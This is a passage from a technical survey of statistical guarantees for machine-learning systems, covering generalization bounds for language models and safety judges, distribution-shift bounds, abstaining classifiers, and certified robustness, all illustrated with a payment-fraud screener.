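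In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues bounded the loss per token of models trained in the usual way. Because tokens in a text depend on one another, the proof uses an inequality that allows each term in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. The bound uses the quantity C = (L ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ))/D, where L is the model's length in bits, D is the number of training tokens and K is a finite set used in the proof. The expected loss per token is at most the training loss plus C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, where V is the size of the vocabulary and Σ reflects how much the loss varies.

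Finzi and colleagues compressed each model by rounding its weights to four bits. Developers who want the best model for a given computing budget use about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the term C ln V is about 1.5. This is well below 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly, but it doesn't shrink as models get larger, because the compressed file grows in proportion to the training data.

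*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by how to train it instead of by listing its weights. A teacher model learns from real text. At each step, a student model generates many candidate batches from a known random seed, and the teacher selects one so that the selected batch follows the teacher's distribution. The student then trains on that batch. Anyone with the seed and the list of selections can repeat the process and obtain the same student, so the list is a complete description of the student. Recording each selection takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student, and almost none when their distributions match.

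For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this takes about one bit per parameter, which reduces C ln V to about 0.4. The bound is tighter than four-bit rounding would give, even if rounding did not harm the model. It also improves as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. If that trend continued, the guaranteed gap between training loss and expected loss would approach zero. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model was starting to memorise its data.

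These guarantees apply only to the student model, not to the teacher it learned from. They bound the student's average loss per token on text like the training text, and a low average loss does not limit how often a model gives a false or dangerous answer.

### Reward and agreement with labels

A bound that covers only the fine-tuning of an existing model can measure something closer to usefulness. Because the existing model predates the fine-tuning data, it counts as part of the file format, and only the change to it needs a description. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify them. These matrices usually still take too many bits to describe, so recent work uses adaptors with far fewer trainable parameters.

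Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a lower bound on the expected reward of a model, Qwen3.5-4B. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a program could confirm it was correct and 0 otherwise, so expected reward equals accuracy. The model's answers are partly random, which adds a source of error that ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds do not account for. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw random noise in advance and add it to the score of each possible token. Choosing the token with the highest total has the same effect as sampling, but makes the answer a fixed function of the question, the noise and the model.

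A teacher model was first trained with ordinary LoRA, and a much more compressible student then learned to imitate it. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The training sets were large, at 439,000 to 2.5 million questions.

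Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study models that judge whether a text is safe. They bound how often the judge disagrees with the safety labels in a dataset, which on one benchmark came from a majority vote of five people. Their most compact adaptor can change an eight-billion-parameter judge with a description of about 80 bits. The ranges below cover five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, at δ = 0.05:

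| Benchmark | Training cases | Bound on error, compact adaptor | Held-out error, compact adaptor | Held-out error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

With 300,567 cases, the bound is within about two points of the held-out error. But the compact judges make more errors than ordinary LoRA judges, whose bounds were vacuous on every benchmark. The ordinary judges' adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, so even that dataset was too small to give them a non-vacuous bound.

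### Compared with a held-out test

An owner who only wants to know the error rate should usually hold out some data. On Egida, the smallest benchmark, an ordinary LoRA version of the 0.6-billion-parameter judge misclassified about 17 of 196 held-out cases. The binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 15% on its risk, even after allowing for a choice among six LoRA settings. The best bound from the training data for the same judge was 36.7% and applied to a less accurate version. The comparison is similar for Zhu and colleagues. They could have held out 4,096 questions, less than 1% of each training set, and obtained a margin of about 2 points for the more accurate teacher.

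Lamb and colleagues ran their own comparison of training-data and held-out bounds, varying the share of data held out. Training-data bounds were tighter when that share was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida. Held-out bounds became tighter once the share reached about 10% on the two smallest benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. They object that a held-out test gives a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit one the same bound if both make the same number of errors. This is a disadvantage for someone studying why models generalize, but the owner of a payment screener has no reason to prefer the smaller adaptor.

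The stronger case for these bounds is that they help explain why a model generalizes, whereas a held-out test can only show that it does. A network with billions of parameters could memorize its training data, and a short description of the trained network is evidence that it has not.

A method from Bazinet and colleagues may make the need to compress the model first less of an obstacle. It starts with a simple substitute model that has a good bound, then measures how often the original model disagrees with it on fresh cases. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or the two disagree, so its risk is at most the sum of the two rates. If the substitute's risk is at most 8% and they disagree on at most 3% of payments, the original's risk is at most 11%. The fresh payments need no labels, so they are easier to obtain.

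All the bounds on fine-tuned models require the original model to be independent of the fine-tuning sample. This is hard to check for public benchmarks, because the web text used to train the original model may include them. Lamb and colleagues say only that they know of no such overlap for their judges.

The bounds also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. For a payment screener, this can be a stronger assumption than a held-out test requires, because the training data may go back several years while the test can use last month's payments. For a judge, changing the model whose answers it checks, or even that model's system prompt, invalidates the bound. Zhu and colleagues show how to obtain a new bound if labelled cases from the new distribution are available. The new bound has no term for description length because training never used those cases,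 so the method is an ordinary held-out test.

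## Guarantees when deployment data differ from training data

When the distribution of payments changes, the owner needs an assumption that connects the *source* distribution, which produced the labelled payments, with the *target* distribution, which produces the payments the screener checks in use. The owner usually has some data from both, but recent payments are mostly unlabelled because a bank may not learn for weeks which ones were fraudulent.

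### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes only how common each kind of payment is. For example, foreign payments might make up 10% of the screener's test but 40% of payments in August. Concept shift changes the labelling rule, as with the small purchases that gangs use to check stolen cards. A third kind, *label shift*, changes the shares of the labels, but the payments with each label look the same as before. This could happen after thieves steal a retailer's card records, if fraud rises from 0.5% to 2% of payments but the thieves buy the same things as earlier thieves did.

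Label shift can raise a screener's overall error rate even when its error rates on fraudulent payments and on genuine ones stay the same. Suppose the 10,000 test payments included 50 frauds, and the 100 errors were 20 missed frauds and 80 false alarms. The screener then misses 40% of frauds and flags 0.8% of genuine payments. When fraud rises to 2% of payments, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. An owner who knows the new share of fraud can calculate the new error rate from the old test. The owner can't do this under concept shift, because the old labels no longer show which payments are fraudulent.

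Real shifts often combine these kinds, and the screener can cause some of them itself by driving thieves to new tactics.

### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, the owner can correct the old test by giving more weight to the inputs that have become more common. Write P(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities of input x in the source and the target, and give each test payment the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). If L(x) is the expected loss on input x, the average weighted loss in the source is

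Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · L(x) = Σ Q(x) · L(x)

which is the risk in the target. In the August example, foreign payments get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and domestic ones a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the screener erred on 30 of the 1,000 foreign test payments and 70 of the 9,000 domestic ones, its estimated error rate in August is (30 × 4 + 70 × 2/3)/10,000, or about 1.7%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate now depends heavily on a few payments with large weights. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of test cases divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 2, so the 10,000 payments give about as much precision as 5,000 unweighted ones. If only 1% of the test payments had been foreign, their weight would have been 40 and the effective sample size about 610. Hoeffding's margin grows even faster,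 in proportion to the largest possible weight. It rises from 1.4 percentage points without weighting to 5.4 with a weight of 4 and 54 with a weight of 40.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Reweighting the old scans cannot correct for this, because none of them show the disease. Even with overlap, the owner must assume that the labelling rule has not changed, and cannot confirm this from unlabelled payments.

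The weights are easy to calculate when there are only two groups of payments, but when each payment is described by 20 numbers, the owner usually has to estimate them, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish source payments from target payments. If the two samples are equally large and this classifier gives a payment probability p of coming from the target, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). A guarantee proved for the true weights may not hold when these estimates are used instead.

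### An error that unlabelled data cannot reveal

In work published between 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed a bound for the target error that does not require overlap. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a later form of it. Let h be the screener, and let f be any rule in some class F, such as all rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 numbers with a cut-off. The derivation takes three steps:

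1. On target payments, h errs only where f errs or where the two disagree.
2. Their rate of disagreement on target payments is at most their rate on source payments plus the *discrepancy*, the largest amount by which h's disagreement with any rule in F increases from source to target.
3. On source payments, h and f disagree only where one of them errs.

Adding these up and choosing the best f gives

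target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy + λ

where λ, the *best joint error*, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in F achieves. If the screener's source error is 1%, the discrepancy is 2 percentage points, and the best rule errs on 0.8% of source payments and 0.9% of target payments, the target error is at most 4.7%.

The owner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled payments, and the number needed grows with the VC dimension of F. But λ depends on the target labels. Two versions of August could contain exactly the same payments, with the old labelling rule still applying in the first, while in the second a gang has made half of all small online purchases fraudulent. No method can use the unlabelled data to tell which version is real, although λ may be tiny in the first and large in the second. The bound is therefore useful only if λ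 is small, and the owner has to justify that assumption in some other way, such as from knowledge of how fraud works.

Reducing the visible terms can make things worse. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting the source payments until the discrepancy almost disappears can increase λ by any amount without anyone noticing.

Stavropoulos keeps the source distribution unchanged and improves the third step. He trains a predictor so that its disagreement with every rule f on source payments is at most f's own source error plus a small ε. The predictor's source error then drops out of the bound, so its target error is at most the discrepancy plus λ plus ε. In the example, a predictor trained to match the best rule's source error of 0.8% would have a bound of 4.5%. If the discrepancy stayed the same, the new method would reduce this to about 3.7%.

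*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) combines the two kinds of shift in one bound and provides estimators for both. Measuring concept shift still requires some labels from the target.

### The worst case within a chosen distance

The owner can assume a limit on how far the distribution has moved without specifying how it has changed. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a system to minimise its worst risk over all distributions within a chosen distance, the *radius*, of the source. Under the same assumption, a finished screener's worst risk over these distributions is an upper bound on its risk in deployment. If the distance is between joint distributions of payments and labels, the bound also covers concept shift.

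The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A screener error is one such event, so if the screener's source error is 1% and the total variation distance is at most 0.05, its target error is at most 6%. The worst case occurs when 5% of payments, all of which the screener labelled correctly, are replaced by payments that it labels incorrectly.

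Another common choice is the KL divergence of the target from the source, and suppose this is at most 0.1. Recording only whether the screener erred, and discarding everything else about each payment, cannot increase the divergence. The target error q must then satisfy

q ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.99) ≤ 0.1

and the largest such q is about 8%. Both calculations treat the source error as known. Starting instead from 1.2%, the upper limit of the exact interval from the test, gives 6.2% for total variation and 8.7% for KL divergence.

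The radius is hard to choose, but past shifts provide some evidence. If the screener's error rate differed by two percentage points between two earlier months, the total variation distance between those months' distributions was at least 0.02, apart from sampling error. The distance may have been much larger, though, and estimating it directly takes an impractical amount of data when each payment has many features. An operational limit can be better evidence. If the bank can ensure that new kinds of attack make up at most 5% of payments, and the other payments keep the same distribution as in training, the total variation distance from the training distribution is at most 0.05.

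The owner can also start from the largest acceptable error and calculate how large a shift it allows. For a limit of 5%, the shift can be at most 0.04 in total variation distance or about 0.041 in KL divergence. Somebody still has to judge whether a larger shift is likely. Assuming a small shift makes the guarantee look better, so it would be sensible for someone other than the screener's developer to make that judgment.

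A larger radius also has a cost in training, because the system prepares for shifts that may never happen. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove finite-sample bounds that include this cost. They measure shift by the Wasserstein distance D, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the source into the target. They also assume that the data and losses are bounded and that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L. The bounds limit a decision's excess risk in the target, and each contains two terms that depend on the training method:

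- Ordinary training has a shift term of L · D and no robustness cost.
- DRO with radius r reduces the shift term to L times the part of D that exceeds r. It adds a penalty equal to the most that any shift within the radius can raise the expected loss of the best source decision.
- *Robust satisficing* accepts a training loss up to ε above the minimum, and uses this freedom to find a decision whose loss grows as slowly as possible with distance. Its shift term is k · D, where k is at most L, and its added cost is ε.

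All three bounds also include the difference between the lowest achievable risks in the source and the target, plus a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. An earlier bound for robust satisficing had an error that shrank only as n^(−1/d) for data with d dimensions. With 20 dimensions and a million examples, n^(−1/d) is about 0.5 and 1/√n is 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

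A better bound does not always mean a better decision. In an example from the same paper, the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in the source and 3 in the target. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which has a loss of 0 in the source and 2 in the target. DRO with a radius of 0.5 chooses the same x, and its bound is also 2, because the penalty cancels the reduction in the shift term. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.6 in the source but only 0.2 in the target. Its bound on the target loss is 1.4.

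Li and colleagues conclude that DRO has the advantage when we know the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when we know the direction but greatly underestimate the size. Without such information, we have no principled way to set r or ε. These bounds also do not apply directly to the screener's error count, because a tiny change in a payment can flip its label and move the loss from 0 to 1.

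### Methods that may decline to answer

A system that labels payments could send unfamiliar ones to a human reviewer instead of labeling them. A guarantee could then limit both its errors on the payments it labels and the number of ordinary payments it sends for review.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary test inputs, including inputs chosen by an opponent who knows the classifier. Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h on labelled data. It then takes a batch of unlabelled test inputs and searches for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It declines to classify every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

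Rejectron works if the true labelling rule belongs to the class and has not changed. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so if h made many errors on the remaining test inputs, the search would find the true rule and continue. Rejectron also declines few ordinary inputs, because it never declines a training input and fresh inputs from the same distribution resemble the training inputs.

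Suppose Rejectron is given a million training payments and a million test payments, and uses a class of VC dimension 21, such as weighted sums of 20 numbers with a cut-off. At δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that Rejectron mislabels at most 3.0% of the test payments, even if an opponent chose all of them. It would also decline at most 3.0% of a million ordinary payments, but it may decline all of the opponent's payments.

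After a natural shift, the share of payments the system declines depends on how much the source and target distributions overlap. If the system declines 1% of source payments, and no payment is more than four times as common in the target as in the source, it declines at most 4% of target payments.

The assumption of a perfect rule is a serious limitation for payments. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η in both source and target, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can in general guarantee fewer errors and refusals than some constant times √η. For η = 0.8%, √η is about 9%. The method also needs a whole batch of inputs before it can decide which to decline, so a bank could use it for a daily review but not to approve each payment within seconds. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it when the training data underrepresent a group of people, because it may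 decline members of that group much more often.

Rejectron relies on repeatedly finding the best rule in a class, which can take an impractical amount of computation. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for faster methods by letting the learner decline the whole target dataset at once. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either rejects or accepts and produces a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

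- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its classifier's target error is at most ε. When no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything. But completeness applies only when there is no covariate shift, so the learner may still reject a harmless change, such as an increase in foreign payments that the screener would have labelled correctly.

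One method computes the averages of the inputs, of their squares, and of products of several inputs, and compares these between source and target. If any differ too much, the learner rejects the target data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The comparison is useful because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of this kind. If these match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. The method works for any rule that lies between two polynomials whose average squared difference is small.

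Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to some neural networks that predict numbers. Their guarantee adds the lowest source error in the class to λ and ε, with errors measured by squared loss. The table gives the main results for inputs with d dimensions. A *halfspace* is a rule that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and Õ hides logarithmic factors:

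| Class of rules | Distribution of source inputs | Assumes a perfect rule | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a cut-off of zero | Log-concave, a family that includes the Gaussian | No | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Yes | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on values of ±1 | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on values of ±1 | No | d^Õ(m⁶/ε²) |
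| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on values of ±1 | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with limits on extreme values of polynomials | No | Polynomial in d, 1/ε and the largest label |

Only some of these running times are practical. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, d^(log 1/ε) is about 1,000 and d^(1/ε²) is about 10^130. Shift also makes learning much harder for some classes. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning of convex sets takes time exponential in d, whereas ordinary learning needs an exponent of only about √d for a fixed error.

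These results allow any target inputs, but they all restrict the source inputs, and real payments are not Gaussian. Some restriction appears necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that if the source distribution can be anything, rejecting a whole dataset is computationally as hard as declining individual inputs. An efficient method for halfspaces would then also solve a long-standing open problem in learning logical formulas. The researchers avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request correct labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target data. That could work where an expert can label any example, but not for card payments, because nobody can find out whether an invented payment would have been fraudulent.

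### Testing the repairs on simulated shifts

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that answer only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. Their certificate bounds the error rate among the answers given, using the exact binomial calculation on fresh i.i.d. labelled cases. Before drawing these cases, they fix the score and the order in which they will test thresholds. To certify J groups of cases separately, they give each group a failure probability of δ/J.

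Even without shift, there may be too little data to grant a certificate. If the target is at most 10% errors among the answers, the true rate is 5%, and δ is 0.05, an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate requires 179 answered cases for one group, or 450 per group for fifty groups. If the true rate is 9%, the requirement for fifty groups rises to 13,407 cases per group. One language model that chose which software tool to call could answer every request with a certified precision of 70%, but only 17% of requests with a certified precision of 90%.

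To study shift, Priye and colleagues used CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which fall outside the topics it handles. They trained five models and ran 30 repetitions with each, keeping certification data separate from deployment data. Across eleven scenarios, they either changed the share of out-of-scope requests (label shift) or turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs (concept shift).

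When out-of-scope requests rose from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%, the old system's precision fell to 75.3%. Resampling the certification data with the exact weights raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated by a classifier, it answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 86.7%, below the study's usual target of 90%. Knowing the exact size of the shift was therefore important, but the owner of a real system would seldom know it. These precision figures exclude repetitions in which the system answered nothing.

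Concept shift was harder to repair. The inputs had not changed, so every input had a weight of 1 and reweighting had no effect. At a severity of 5%, recertifying the system with new labels brought precision to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate, so the system answered no requests. This was correct under the certificate's rules, but recertification required labels from after the shift.

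The owner also has to notice that new labels are needed. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, correcting for the repeated checks. It detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Until the monitor raised an alarm, the system would keep answering under a certificate that no longer applied.

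## Guarantees against altered inputs and poisoned training data

If the screener declines a thief's payment, the thief can alter it slightly and try again. Bounds under distribution shift limit the error rate over many payments, so they don't guarantee that the screener will decline a particular altered payment. A *certificate* is a proof that, for one input, no change within a stated set alters the system's output. The set must be defined exactly, such as all changes of less than one euro to a payment's amount, with everything else kept the same.

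Most certificates cover all inputs within some distance of the original. The *L∞ distance* between two inputs is the largest difference in any single number, and the *L2 distance* is the straight-line distance. In an image, each number is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

Surviving every attack so far is much weaker evidence than a certificate. A standard attack, *projected gradient descent*, changes the input in many small steps, each in the direction that most weakens the current label, while staying within the permitted set. An attack that flips the label has found a counterexample, but if it fails, a better attack may still find one. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting cycle of attacks and defences. Training on attacked inputs stopped the early single-step attacks,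 so attackers began taking several steps. Researchers responded with defensive distillation, which attackers also got around. A certificate ends this cycle for the changes in its set, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

An owner can combine certificates with a held-out test. If the screener labels 9,500 of 10,000 i.i.d. test payments correctly and has a certificate for each of those labels, its *certified accuracy* is 95%. By the binomial calculation, its error rate on future payments is at most about 5.5%, even if an opponent alters every one of them, as long as each alteration stays within the certified set.

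### Pushing a box through a network

Consider a tiny screener with two inputs, the amount of a payment (x₁) and the card's recent average amount (x₂), both rescaled. It has two neurons, a and b, and labels the payment genuine if its score is positive:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  b = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  score = 3 − a − b

A payment with x₁ = x₂ = 5 has a score of 3. Suppose a thief can raise or lower each input by up to 1, for example by making a few small purchases first to change the average. The possible inputs then form a box in which both numbers run from 4 to 6. *Interval bound propagation* carries these ranges through the network:

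1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 4 − 6 = −2 and 6 − 4 = 2, and so does x₂ − x₁.
2. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so a and b both lie between 0 and 2.
3. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

This does not prove that the label stays the same, because a negative score would mean a different label. But the score could reach −1 only if a and b were both 2, which is impossible because at most one of them can be above zero. The intervals include −1 because they bound a and b separately.

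*Branch and bound* recovers it by splitting the box into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then b = 0 and the score is at least 3 − 2 = 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then a = 0 and the score is again at least 1. The score is positive in both cases, so the payment is certified.

A verifier can also replace the intervals with straight lines. When z = x₁ − x₂ is between −2 and 2, a is never above (z + 2)/2 and b is never above (2 − z)/2. These two lines always add up to 2, which proves that the score is at least 1 without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually give looser bounds, and the best verifiers use them to bound each case and then split the cases that remain undecided. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits may produce a billion.

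### How large a network a verifier can handle

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these programs on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it can't decide.

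Thirteen programs entered the 2026 competition, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 2,679. α,β-CROWN had also come first among the seven programs ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

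The 94% is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on somebody's own network. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. The designers of some other benchmarks removed the easy problems. The winner's results on seven benchmarks show how much they vary:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
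|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Recognising signs with a binary network | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
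| Tiny ImageNet | Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. For transformers with about 70,000 parameters, it left 77 of 200 problems undecided. Transformers multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly. Even the largest network here is much smaller than language models with billions of parameters.

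Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. These counts include both false alarms and false proofs, but only a false proof makes a guarantee untrue.

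False proofs are hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer. The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 ViT properties, compared with the winner's 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which their attacks found counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could report every property as proved and probably lose no points. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. To expose such faults, one benchmark contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and another consists of logic puzzles with known solutions. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an owner who relies on a certificate is also relying on the verifier's code being correct.

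### Limiting how fast the score can change

A network has a *Lipschitz constant* of K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the score by more than K · d. When the score is m away from the cut-off, no change shorter than m/K can flip the label. The tiny screener's score is 3 − |x₁ − x₂|, which has a Lipschitz constant of √2 for L2 distance. The score at the centre of the box is 3, so the certified radius there is 3/√2, or about 2.1. This covers the whole box, because the corners are about 1.4 from the centre.

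The exact constant of a large network is usually impractical to compute. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit, but often a very loose one. In the tiny screener, the layer that takes the differences has a constant of 2, the neurons have 1, and the final sum has √2. Their product is twice the true constant, so the certified radius halves to about 1.1 and no longer reaches the corners. If each of 30 layers loosened the limit by another factor of two, the radius would shrink about a billionfold.

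*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by giving every layer a constant of 1. The network multiplies its inputs by *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect them without changing any distance. It also moves some image features one position sideways, up or down, and takes absolute values of others. Ordinary training would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal, so each update multiplies the matrix by another that is orthogonal or very nearly so. After each pass through the data, the training program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

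This method works for networks with one to two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report these results for their largest networks:

| Images | Certified L2 radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 36/255, or 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255, or 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 36/255, or 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
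| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, so an owner would have to choose between better accuracy and a larger certified radius. Ordinary networks label well over 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Hu and colleagues claim the best certified results of any Lipschitz network. Their lead is 8 points at radius 1 but only half a point at the smaller radius, where an earlier network in their comparison reached 40.7% with extra computer-generated training images.

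Even a radius of 1 is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An L2 distance of 1 allows one number to change from 0 to 1, or all of them to change by 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* works with almost any network, because it uses only the network's answers. The owner adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, records the label, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an L2 length below

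radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter which label is most common. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 1 − pA = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If the change has length d and there are only two labels, the worst network gives the winning label to copies on one side of a plane perpendicular to the change, and the cloud moves directly towards the other side. Only the noise along that direction matters, so the winner's probability falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals the formula above when pB = 1 − pA.

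The owner has to estimate pA from a limited number of copies, using the same binomial calculation as for a held-out test. The number of copies limits the radius even when they all get the same label. In that case, with σ = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.1%, the certified radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. More noise gives a larger radius for the same pA, but makes the copies harder to label.

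Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high when security is critical. But the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability, so reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes about three times as many copies. Their objection to the amount of computation is more serious, because with 10,000 copies per payment, the screener would have to run ten billion times a year.

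### From certificates to security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A screener that calls every payment genuine would have an unlimited certified radius on all of them, including the fraudulent ones. A fraudulent payment that a thief has already altered can also be certified, but the certificate shows only that further small changes would leave it labelled genuine.

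How much this matters depends on how much the thief can change a payment. If the thief can change it by at most ε, and the payment that arrives has a certified radius above ε, then the original lies within that radius and must have had the same label. A thief who can change a payment by more than the certified radius could have turned one that the screener would decline into one that it confidently approves.

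The certificate must also measure distance in a way that matches what opponents can do. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one norm can fail to cover small changes measured in another. An L2 radius of r for an input with d numbers guarantees an L∞ radius of only r/√d, which is why a radius of 1 allowed so little change across a whole photograph. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees can change its pixels much more than that, although a person still sees the same object. A card thief can switch to another shop, wait until evening or split one purchase into three, and none of these changes has to be small in any standard norm. A bank would need a set of allowed changes based on what thieves are able and willing to do, and its fraud investigators could probably define that set better than the screener's developers.

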